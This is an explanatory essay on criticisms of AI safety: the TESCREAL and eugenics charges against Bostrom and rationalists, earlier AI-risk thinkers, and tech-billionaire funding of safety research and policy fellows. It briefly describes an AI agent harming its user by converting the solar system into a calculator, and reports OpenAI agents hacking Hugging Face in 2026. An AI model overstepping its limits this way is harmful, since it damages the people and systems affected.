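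Transhumanism also shaped the definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted such risks into four kinds. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives but realises very little of what was possible and desirable, and in a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value. All but the first are defined in terms of posthumanity. One of his crunches is a stable world government, perhaps religious or ecological, that stops technological progress for good. A reader without transhumanist hopes might find some versions of that world pleasant. These definitions are better evidence of descent from transhumanism than any private email, because they make the hope for posthumans part of what the central term meant.

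His example of dangerous AI doesn't depend on any of this. Someone tells a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A person who is happy with unenhanced humans could still worry about that.

Gebru and Torres emphasize the phrase "dysgenic pressures" in the same paper, but the full passage is less damning. Bostrom gave one paragraph to the worry that humans could evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". He then gave three reasons for calm. IQ scores had risen sharply over the past century, although he was unsure whether people had become more intelligent. He expected genetic engineering to soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. He also thought natural selection works so slowly that other developments would make the question "moot". He thought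 crunches in general were much less likely than bangs.

Two details still count against him. Although Bostrom argues against the danger, he listed dysgenic pressures above the chance that the technology for becoming posthuman would prove too difficult, and he says he listed the risks of each kind in rough order of probability. His second reassurance is also that parents will select for intelligence, which is a second-wave eugenic remedy for a first-wave eugenic worry.

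Bostrom returned to the theme in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he argued that on certain assumptions the only way to avoid long-term disaster is "taking control of our own evolution". That would require a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top. This resembles Huxley's managing director, but by this time Bostrom was worried about where evolution might go once advanced technology drove it. He disliked the old state programmes and called the idea of a better world through a centrally imposed vision "passé", but he liked the idea of enhancing children. In 2003 he speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom enhancement had made bright, beautiful, healthy and happy. Dunér compares this with a claim by the eugenicist Herbert Brewer, who in 1935 expected parents to feel a deeper bond with a child conceived through eugenic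 choice.

### The 1996 email and the 1994 statement

Bostrom was in his early twenties when he sent the email that led Torres to look into eugenics. He wrote that he liked his sentence about black people's intelligence and thought it was true, and he used the slur to illustrate how others would hear the sentence. In January 2023, after learning that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, he published the email himself with an apology.

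In January 2023, Nick Bostrom apologized for his 1996 email, repudiating it and calling the slur in it repulsive. He said that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes produces differences in cognitive capacity, and he left it to others to say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. Torres and other readers noticed that he had not ruled out a genetic contribution. Bostrom also raised the question of whether he supported eugenics and answered no, "not as the term is commonly understood", adding that he was in favour of letting parents use genetic screening. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

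Although the email is good evidence about Bostrom in 1996, it does little to show intellectual descent from Galton. *The Bell Curve*, published two years earlier, had started a furious public argument about race and IQ, so a young man who liked provocation could have come to the subject without Huxley's influence.

The same argument produced a document that AI researchers later quoted. In December 1994 the Wall Street Journal printed *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson with 52 signatories. It defined intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. It also defended IQ tests against the charge of bias and described differences between the average scores of racial groups. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter included the statement's definition in their 2007 collection of about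 seventy definitions of intelligence. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft quoted the statement's definition near the start of the first version of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), and removed it from a later version after critics pointed out where it came from.

How much did Legg and Hutter take from it? They settled on a definition of their own, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also turned it into a formula:

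Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and V is the total reward it can expect to earn in an environment μ. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula has no term for human groups or inheritance, and it applies equally to a chess program and a person.

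The borrowed definition shows that these researchers found IQ psychology unremarkable, and perhaps that they read little of what they cited. It does not show that they shared Gottfredson's views on race. Gebru and Torres could argue more plausibly from the idea of a single general scale of ability. Charles Spearman proposed this idea for humans in 1904, in a tradition Galton began, and the term "artificial general intelligence" partly reflects it. But that would be a charge against the companies building AGI, and both of these papers are about measuring what machines can do, not about making them safe.

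### A conference in Berkeley

The most recent evidence concerns who is welcome in rationalist circles. In June 2024 the Guardian reported that guests at Manifest, a conference on forecasting and prediction markets (where people bet on future events), included a self-described "liberal eugenicist" and speakers with racist and misogynistic connections. The conference took place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue where the rationalist nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure hosts conferences.

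The organisers, from Manifold, a prediction-market company that had hired the venue, replied that they had invited people for their interest in forecasting or their following as writers, not for their views on race. That may be true of each invitation, but it doesn't explain why so many people with such views were invited. Several effective altruists raised the same question on their movement's forum. The episode shows that some prominent rationalists will share a stage with people who want to revive arguments about heredity and race. It is much weaker evidence about an engineer who tests models for hidden backdoors and has never been to Lighthaven.

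Surveys could show how common these attitudes are, but the available ones cover other topics. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers in 2024 and found hardly any conservatives among them. This does not refute the charge, because eugenics also had progressive supporters, including Huxley, who became the first head of UNESCO.

### Ancestors missing from the family tree

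The fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines is older than the Extropians. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal Science in 1960 that a machine might act so fast that nobody could step in before it finished, so people had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He compared this to old stories about magic that grants a wish too literally. Wiener doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because he had also written to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, in 1949 to warn him that automation would throw people out of work.

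In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every such task could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both built on his argument. Good also thought that human survival depended on building the machine soon, so the mixture of hope and dread that Gebru and Torres find in the TESCREAL bundle predates the bundle.

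Those who make the charge can fairly reply that Turing, Wiener and Good left remarks and articles, while the institutes, grants and jobs came later, largely through transhumanists and effective altruists. The Extropians therefore belong in a history of the institutions, but a history of the argument doesn't need them, because Wiener and Good had published its main steps by 1965.

Several of the scientists who now give the warning its authority also came to it late and for their own reasons. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, took up Wiener's problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because thousands of copies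 can share what each one learns. Yoshua Bengio has said that ChatGPT made him think human-level AI was much closer than he had believed. They did not work in isolation. Russell had read Bostrom and wrote a 2014 article with Tegmark, and Gebru may be right that a talk with Tegmark influenced Bengio. But the reasons Hinton and Bengio give concern how neural networks behave, and people can check them without knowing anything about Extropy.

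### The replies to Gebru and Torres

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and LessWrong, has mocked the acronym TESCREAL by saying that he has never met a cosmist in his life, yet "apparently I'm great friends with them". The history weakens his point a little. Ben Goertzel, who wrote the cosmist manifesto, was research director of Yudkowsky's institute in the late 2000s. In 2010, however, Goertzel publicly attacked what he called the institute's "scary idea", that AGI would probably destroy humanity unless its builders could prove it safe.

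James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, went further and called the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory. They argue that it lumps together mutually exclusive philosophies. Transhumanism does include opposing views. Dunér lists socially progressive, anarchist, Buddhist, Christian and Ayn Randian varieties, and Hughes himself wants a welfare state that keeps enhanced people roughly equal. Hughes also has a stake in the dispute, since he once ran the World Transhumanist Association and founded the institute with Bostrom. The institute publishes the journal where Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared.

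It is mostly unfair to call Gebru and Torres's argument a conspiracy theory. They rely on public evidence such as mailing lists, board memberships and investments, and they say many AI researchers have no idea how close they are to the TESCREAL bundle, so they aren't accusing those researchers of conspiring. Gebru's remark to Time about a "concerted effort to hide what's going on" is harder to defend.

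Brennan, in the effective-altruist magazine Asterisk, grants more than the others do. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things, but both assume that human minds are not special, that AI will largely decide the future and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very much alike to a medieval peasant, and accepts "TESCREAL" as a word for the shared assumptions, since outsiders need one. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting all of them, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to be posthuman or to settle other planets.

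Brennan also disputes how much longtermist philosophy has to do with worry about AI. Torres stresses the huge numbers of future lives that can make a tiny cut in risk look worth any sacrifice. According to Brennan, people who worry about AI mostly expect it before 2100 and think the danger considerable, so their concern doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Bostrom's 2002 paper supports this. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and only then added that even 1% would deserve serious attention. The huge numbers that Torres quotes come from Bostrom's later work. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts, since anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will put it ahead of climate change, whether or not they accept longtermism.

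The last part of Brennan's essay is weaker. Brennan quotes Torres calling for humanity to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and asks what would happen to premature babies on ventilators. That's a reasonable question to put to Torres, but it doesn't apply to Torres's paper with Gebru, who wants engineers to build well-defined tools. Brennan's essay is the best-known reply from the safety side, but it doesn't discuss eugenics, the charge that made the thesis notorious.

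The journalist Danyl McLauchlan wrote about that charge for Radio New Zealand. He accepted that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans, and reported that effective altruists who mostly want to help the poor are astonished to be accused of being part of a eugenics conspiracy.

In May 2026 Religion News Service carried an objection from Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies machine intelligence. He called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". That reply addresses Lazar's complaint about tone but not his more serious complaint about history, which the examples of Wiener and Good support.

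## Is AI safety a project of tech billionaires?

The claim that tech billionaires are behind AI safety is easier to check than the claim about eugenics, because American foundations publish many of their grants and charities file tax returns. In 2023 and 2024, journalists found that a handful of donors, most of whom got rich in technology, paid for a large part of the field's research, training and policy work, and that some of them also held shares in AI companies. The people in these stories mostly accepted the figures but disagreed about what the money had bought.

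### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Bordelon drew on documents, interviews, fellows' biographies on Horizon's website, and photographs from inside a Senate forum closed to the press.

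Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Bordelon also described Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that AI laws would affect. In 2016 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the next year. In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

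Critics in the article had different objections. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought a focus on extinction would steer Congress away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, whatever they believe about AI. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts to work in congressional offices through a foundation that looked independent.

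Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme did not pursue particular policies or choose which office a fellow joined. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it was "misguided" to think that its funders or grantees wanted to make money. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than anyone else, since smaller developers would be exempt. He and Raji could both be right, because a rule that covers only the largest models burdens the richest companies, while a licence for everyone who works on advanced AI can keep newcomers out. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners".

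Zwetsloot and Levine's weakest answer was about how applicants were selected. Both organisations said they did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, but Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so applicants did not have to share its views. The invitation would still have appealed more to people with those interests.

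### Following one salary

The money for a typical fellow came originally from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff of its own. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts their total giving at more than $5 billion. Open Philanthropy's staff found and assessed grants for them, and in 2022 set aside nearly $3 million for the first class of fellows. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, so that sum would pay about 28 of them for a year, before health insurance and training.

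Zwetsloot explained the next steps to The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon gave its recruits about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made and who makes it. Fellows then talked to offices that might take them, and were placed only if both sides agreed. Horizon paid each fellow to work there full time for a year or two. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to do this, so a senator could get an AI specialist without paying for one. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science run similar programs.

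A fellow could not vote, introduce a bill or settle a senator's position. The office of Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's lieutenants, said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Another lieutenant, Todd Young, had a biosecurity fellow who did little work on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises chip factories and research. Other fellows' work was even further from the extinction debate. Zwetsloot mentioned people working on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and one who helped run the government's free COVID test programme.

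Open Philanthropy's description of the fellows' job included "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues". In an office where nobody else understands the technology, whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence over which options the senator sees. Blumenthal's staff would not say whether their fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Fellows could also stay on after their funding ended, and the Commerce Committee hired its fellow full time.

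Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon would refuse money from anyone who wanted to buy a policy outcome, and that it needed many donors to last. It already had others, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. Yet according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, over four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. By the time of that report, Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican offices, six Democratic offices and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Two fellows had worked on controls on chip exports to China, a cause popular with effective altruists and national security hawks. Others had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

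### RAND and the White House

RAND, a think tank that has long worked for the American military, is a harder case, because its staff helped write a presidential order. Bordelon's October article reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both as he saw fit. That September he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

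Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had meanwhile drafted a licensing plan and said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staffers. In April he emailed it to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's billionaire founder set up, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said this was because the plan was unfinished. Congress never passed a licensing law.

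In December 2023, Bordelon reported that RAND researchers had been "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements in President Biden's October executive order on AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023) quotes the phrase from the opening of his article. Senator Ted Cruz summarized more of Bordelon's findings in a letter to Matheny for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to Cruz, Bordelon found that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on Section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023.

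Cruz, who was not neutral, accused RAND of helping the government to censor Americans and called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, although it was Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. But RAND did not deny that its people had taken part, and a spokesperson described their contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Hiday told Politico that RAND exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy*, a second-hand account, adds that an employee had warned at a staff meeting in October that the Open Philanthropy connection might damage RAND's reputation for rigour.

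Fifteen million dollars is a small part of RAND's budget, most of which comes from the federal government. The money could give RAND's researchers more time for one subject, but not give the funder control of RAND. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded, depended much more on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which together made up nearly all of its funding. CSET's spokeswoman said that the centre chose its own research and recommendations.

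Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the Biden White House under the same 1970 law that Horizon used. Government documents in Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed it monthly, so taxpayers covered his salary, contrary to a common version of the story in which philanthropists pay White House staff. He helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later defended. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

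RAND's victory did not last long. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### The Future of Life Institute's windfall

The largest sum in Bordelon's reporting went to the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. Its first big donor was Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015 that the institute turned into research grants. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, used the institute's tax documents and a filing with the European Union to trace its later finances. The institute had $2.4 million at the start of 2021. That May, Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke currency he had apparently been given only days before. Ben Cumming, the institute's spokesman, put the gift's final value at $665.8 million.

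Critics feared that an organisation with about two dozen staff would now have outsized influence on AI law. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, worried about lobbying of officials who don't understand the technology, and thought that licensing and limits on open-source models could help the leading companies. Cumming replied that the organisation's efforts "pale in comparison" with Big Tech's campaign against regulation.

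He had a point about lobbying. The institute spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, and according to Cumming, the law caps a charity like his at $1 million a year. Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, although they lobby about much more than AI. But lobbying is only one form of influence. Most of the institute's money sat in nonprofits that manage assets and in a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity can make grants for years. Four groups it funded were already advising the US government's new AI Safety Institute.

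Buterin remembers the gift differently. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, he expected the institute to raise between $10 million and $25 million, because so few people were buying the coin. It sold its holding for roughly $500 million. That may be closer to what buyers paid, while the higher figure for the gift may reflect the coins' value on paper. Buterin has also criticised the institute for moving from technical work to political campaigning, so he did not control what it did with his money.

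### Downing Street and the campuses

Politico's London reporters had looked for the same pattern in Britain in September 2023. In March, the government's white paper on AI had described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability". Within six months the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was planning an international summit on AI safety and had set up a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor in Anthropic. The reporters found that three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had received money from donors close to effective altruism. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Another was part of the Alignment Research Center, which had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $3.25 million from a fund set up by Jaan Tallinn, and $1.25 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation. The center promised to return the money from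 Bankman-Fried's foundation.

A government spokesperson denied that effective altruism was steering policy. Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that groups like his had lobbied for years and had not got any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. Public excitement about ChatGPT had peaked in April, the month after the white paper, which is at least as good an explanation as the grants. The article was less reliable on ideas than on money. It claimed that effective altruists broadly want superintelligent AI "at all costs", but many of them want to stop or delay it. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), another investigation of the taskforce, made a similar complaint about private interests a month later.

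The sharpest criticism in Politico's piece came from people within AI safety. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, a safety company Hogarth had also invested in, said close contact with AI firms had made effective altruists "very subservient" to them, and called this regulatory capture. Luke Kemp, Belfield's colleague, opposed lending staff from existential-risk groups to government while those groups had such deep links to the companies.

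*How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (July 2023), by Nitasha Tiku for the Washington Post and reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, reported that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into finding and training people to fight rogue AI. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half. A new fellowship paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for group expenses. Gebru told Tiku that the conversation had been "hijacked". Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said that present harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a strong response, but that it had chosen to work on the theoretical risks because too few other people took them seriously.

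Tiku focused on Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's AI alignment group. He planned to recruit students and "funnel" the most promising into the field, while avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Avoiding those professors justifies the critics' worries more than the size of the stipends does, because it steered students away from the people best able to argue with them. But Mukobi found it hard to believe that AI could cause human extinction when he first encountered the idea as a student. He changed his mind in 2022 as he watched the technology improve, and he told Tiku he understood why some people found the movement cultish.

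### How much money, and whose

The sums in these articles now look small. Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

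The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, compares the main philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information, and its estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the foundation's own total.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1B |
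| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |

If the estimates are roughly right, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the 2025 total and will supply a little over half of the 2026 total. These shares are approximate because the bulletin counts money twice when it passes through two funders. The bulletin also leaves out governments and AI companies' own research.

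The concentration of funding has already caused trouble once. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund began giving in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million across all its causes by September. In November his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, the fund's staff resigned, and grantees had to work out whether to return money. The field lost one of its largest donors within days but kept growing, partly because Moskovitz and Tuna were still funding it.

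Neither of them gives only to AI safety. In Reid (2026), *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promise $4.5 billion between 2026 and 2028 to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. They plan to spend $1 billion of it in 2026, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety that year. Donors who wanted only to hype or protect an AI company would have little reason to give so much to global health.

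Their Anthropic shares are a more serious complication. The Washington Examiner reported that Moskovitz moved a stake worth roughly $500 million to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. By 2026 Forbes estimated that the holding could be as much as 0.8% of the company. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* puts Anthropic's valuation that May at $965 billion, which would make a 0.8% stake worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz says he gets "no personal benefit" from the holding. That answers the suspicion that he is enriching himself, but the charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Even the Against Malaria Foundation now has a financial interest in AI investments, since Coefficient Giving has promised it future equity from them, according to *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and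 biosecurity investments* (2026).

The next funding for AI safety may come more directly from the AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that this money depends on the companies' stock market listings. In October 2026, Anthropic said that about a fifth of its stock would go to public benefit, including earlier pledges by its founders and employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Anthropic named responding to job losses as one possible use and did not say how much would go to AI safety.

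### From paying for it to owning it

The figures show that tech fortunes fund AI safety and some of AI ethics. Calling AI safety "a project of tech billionaires" is a bigger claim, because it implies that the donors started or direct the work, or that it serves their interests.

Tech billionaires did not start AI safety. Open Philanthropy began to prioritise AI risk in 2016, long after Wiener and Good had made the basic argument. Yudkowsky had already concluded that superhuman AI would probably be fatal when Peter Thiel began giving to his institute in the mid-2000s. But AI safety institutions have never gone long without technology money. Yudkowsky's two original backers were internet entrepreneurs, and Tallinn was giving before Open Philanthropy existed. Later donors turned a small circle into a profession, and they had little competition. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised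 longtermism, told New Humanist that effective altruists had deliberately built up academic centres and had done well in philosophy because so few others were investing in it.

Some prominent advocates did not need the donors' money. Geoffrey Hinton spent his career at universities and at Google, which had bought his company. His wealth also came from the technology business, but his warnings hardly help that business. Britain gave its taskforce £100 million of public money, which Hogarth called the largest sum any state had committed to the field. Other campaigners say the donors would rather not fund them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, has argued that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public protest because they could lose their influence inside the companies. If she is right, the donors have shaped the field by withholding money from its most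 radical wing. That complaint is better founded than the claim that they invented the field.

Researchers who accept a grant don't necessarily share the funder's views either. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford more than $1.5 million for an initiative on existential risk run by Paul Edwards, who studies nuclear war and climate change, and the epidemiologist Steve Luby. Edwards told Tiku that AI taking over the computers it would need to end humanity was "not happening", because too many people would be in the way for another 20 or 30 years. He considered climate change the bigger threat.

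A harder test is whether funded groups will oppose companies in which their donors hold shares. Redwood Research, to which Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended giving more than $70 million over two years, supplied its chief scientist for an independent investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigation embarrassed OpenAI, but it is limited evidence of independence because the shares in Moskovitz's foundation are in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Tallinn's record is better evidence. He has invested in Anthropic and DeepMind, yet he donates to the Future of Life Institute and sits on its board. The pause that the institute's letter called for would have applied to both companies. His own fund's priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which would make his shares less valuable if they worked. He could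 still have hoped that rules would hurt competitors more, but off-switches would be a strange choice for that purpose.

Some of the organisations can be described as projects of tech billionaires. Horizon exists because Open Philanthropy incubated it, and Open Philanthropy's grants provided almost all of CSET's funding for years. Moskovitz's preferences could matter without his instructing either one, since Open Philanthropy could choose founders who already shared its concerns and leave them alone. Much of philanthropy works this way. Horizon and CSET both offered proof that they make daily decisions independently, but this doesn't answer the critics' point about who got the money in the first place.

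As AI shares grow in value, organisations that inspect AI companies will find it harder to stay financially independent of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do, refuses money from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. Critics claimed in 2026 that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares had compromised it anyway, but Protos had not verified the accusation. Evaluators with the same policy will have to decide whether it rules out grants from foundations that hold Anthropic stock.

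## Are warnings of extinction a sales pitch or a distraction?

When the heads of several leading AI companies warned in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, many ethics scholars looked for a commercial reason. They claimed that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are, encourage rules that shut out smaller rivals, and draw attention and money away from harms AI already causes. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a warning may distract people from discrimination even if nobody profits from it. A company head may also believe a warning that helps sell the company's product.

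### What the critics said

The March 2023 pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that described a language model as a system for stringing together likely word sequences without reference to meaning. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the paper, criticized the letter in a reply that the DAIR Institute (2023) published three days later. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called it dangerous to be distracted by a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse, and described the academics enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley".

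Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the sales claim more directly on Twitter, saying the letter was "helping those building this stuff sell it". Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute). Her remark comes closer to suggesting a motive than Bender's, which is about the letter's effect.

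That May, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, responded to Hinton's warnings in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Whittaker, who had organised Google workers against a Pentagon drone contract before she left the company, said that such talk was "distracting us from what's real on the ground", above all from the few corporations that control the technology.

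At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others had signed it. Critics quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* pointed instead to exploited labour, stolen data and the climate.

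Bender and Hanna (2023) made the fullest version of the distraction argument in August, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Alex Hanna is a sociologist and research director at DAIR. They accused corporate labs of justifying their posturing with "pseudoscientific research reports" that steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and told the public not to "fall for this maneuver". Scientific American gave the print version a blunter title, "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, divides the field into "boosters", who promise a paradise, and "doomers", who predict a catastrophe. According to a netwars review, also titled *The AI Con* (2025), they treat the two groups as two sides of the same coin, as Gebru and Torres do, and accuse doomers of using "fake scenarios" to frighten people. In the podcast episode *Bernie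 Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat.

### Advertising a dangerous product

The sales pitch argument assumes that people who believe a machine could wipe out humanity will infer that it must be extraordinarily capable, and therefore worth a great deal of money. The warning could then lead them to accept the company's claim about its technology, whether or not the speaker intended it to.

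If company leaders warned of extinction as a sales pitch, they would probably do it most when they wanted money, and stop short of anything that cost them revenue. OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 is a partial precedent. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version because it feared misuse, received a great deal of press coverage, and released the model nine months later. That warning concerned fake news and spam, not extinction, but it led many people in the field to suspect that such warnings were publicity stunts.

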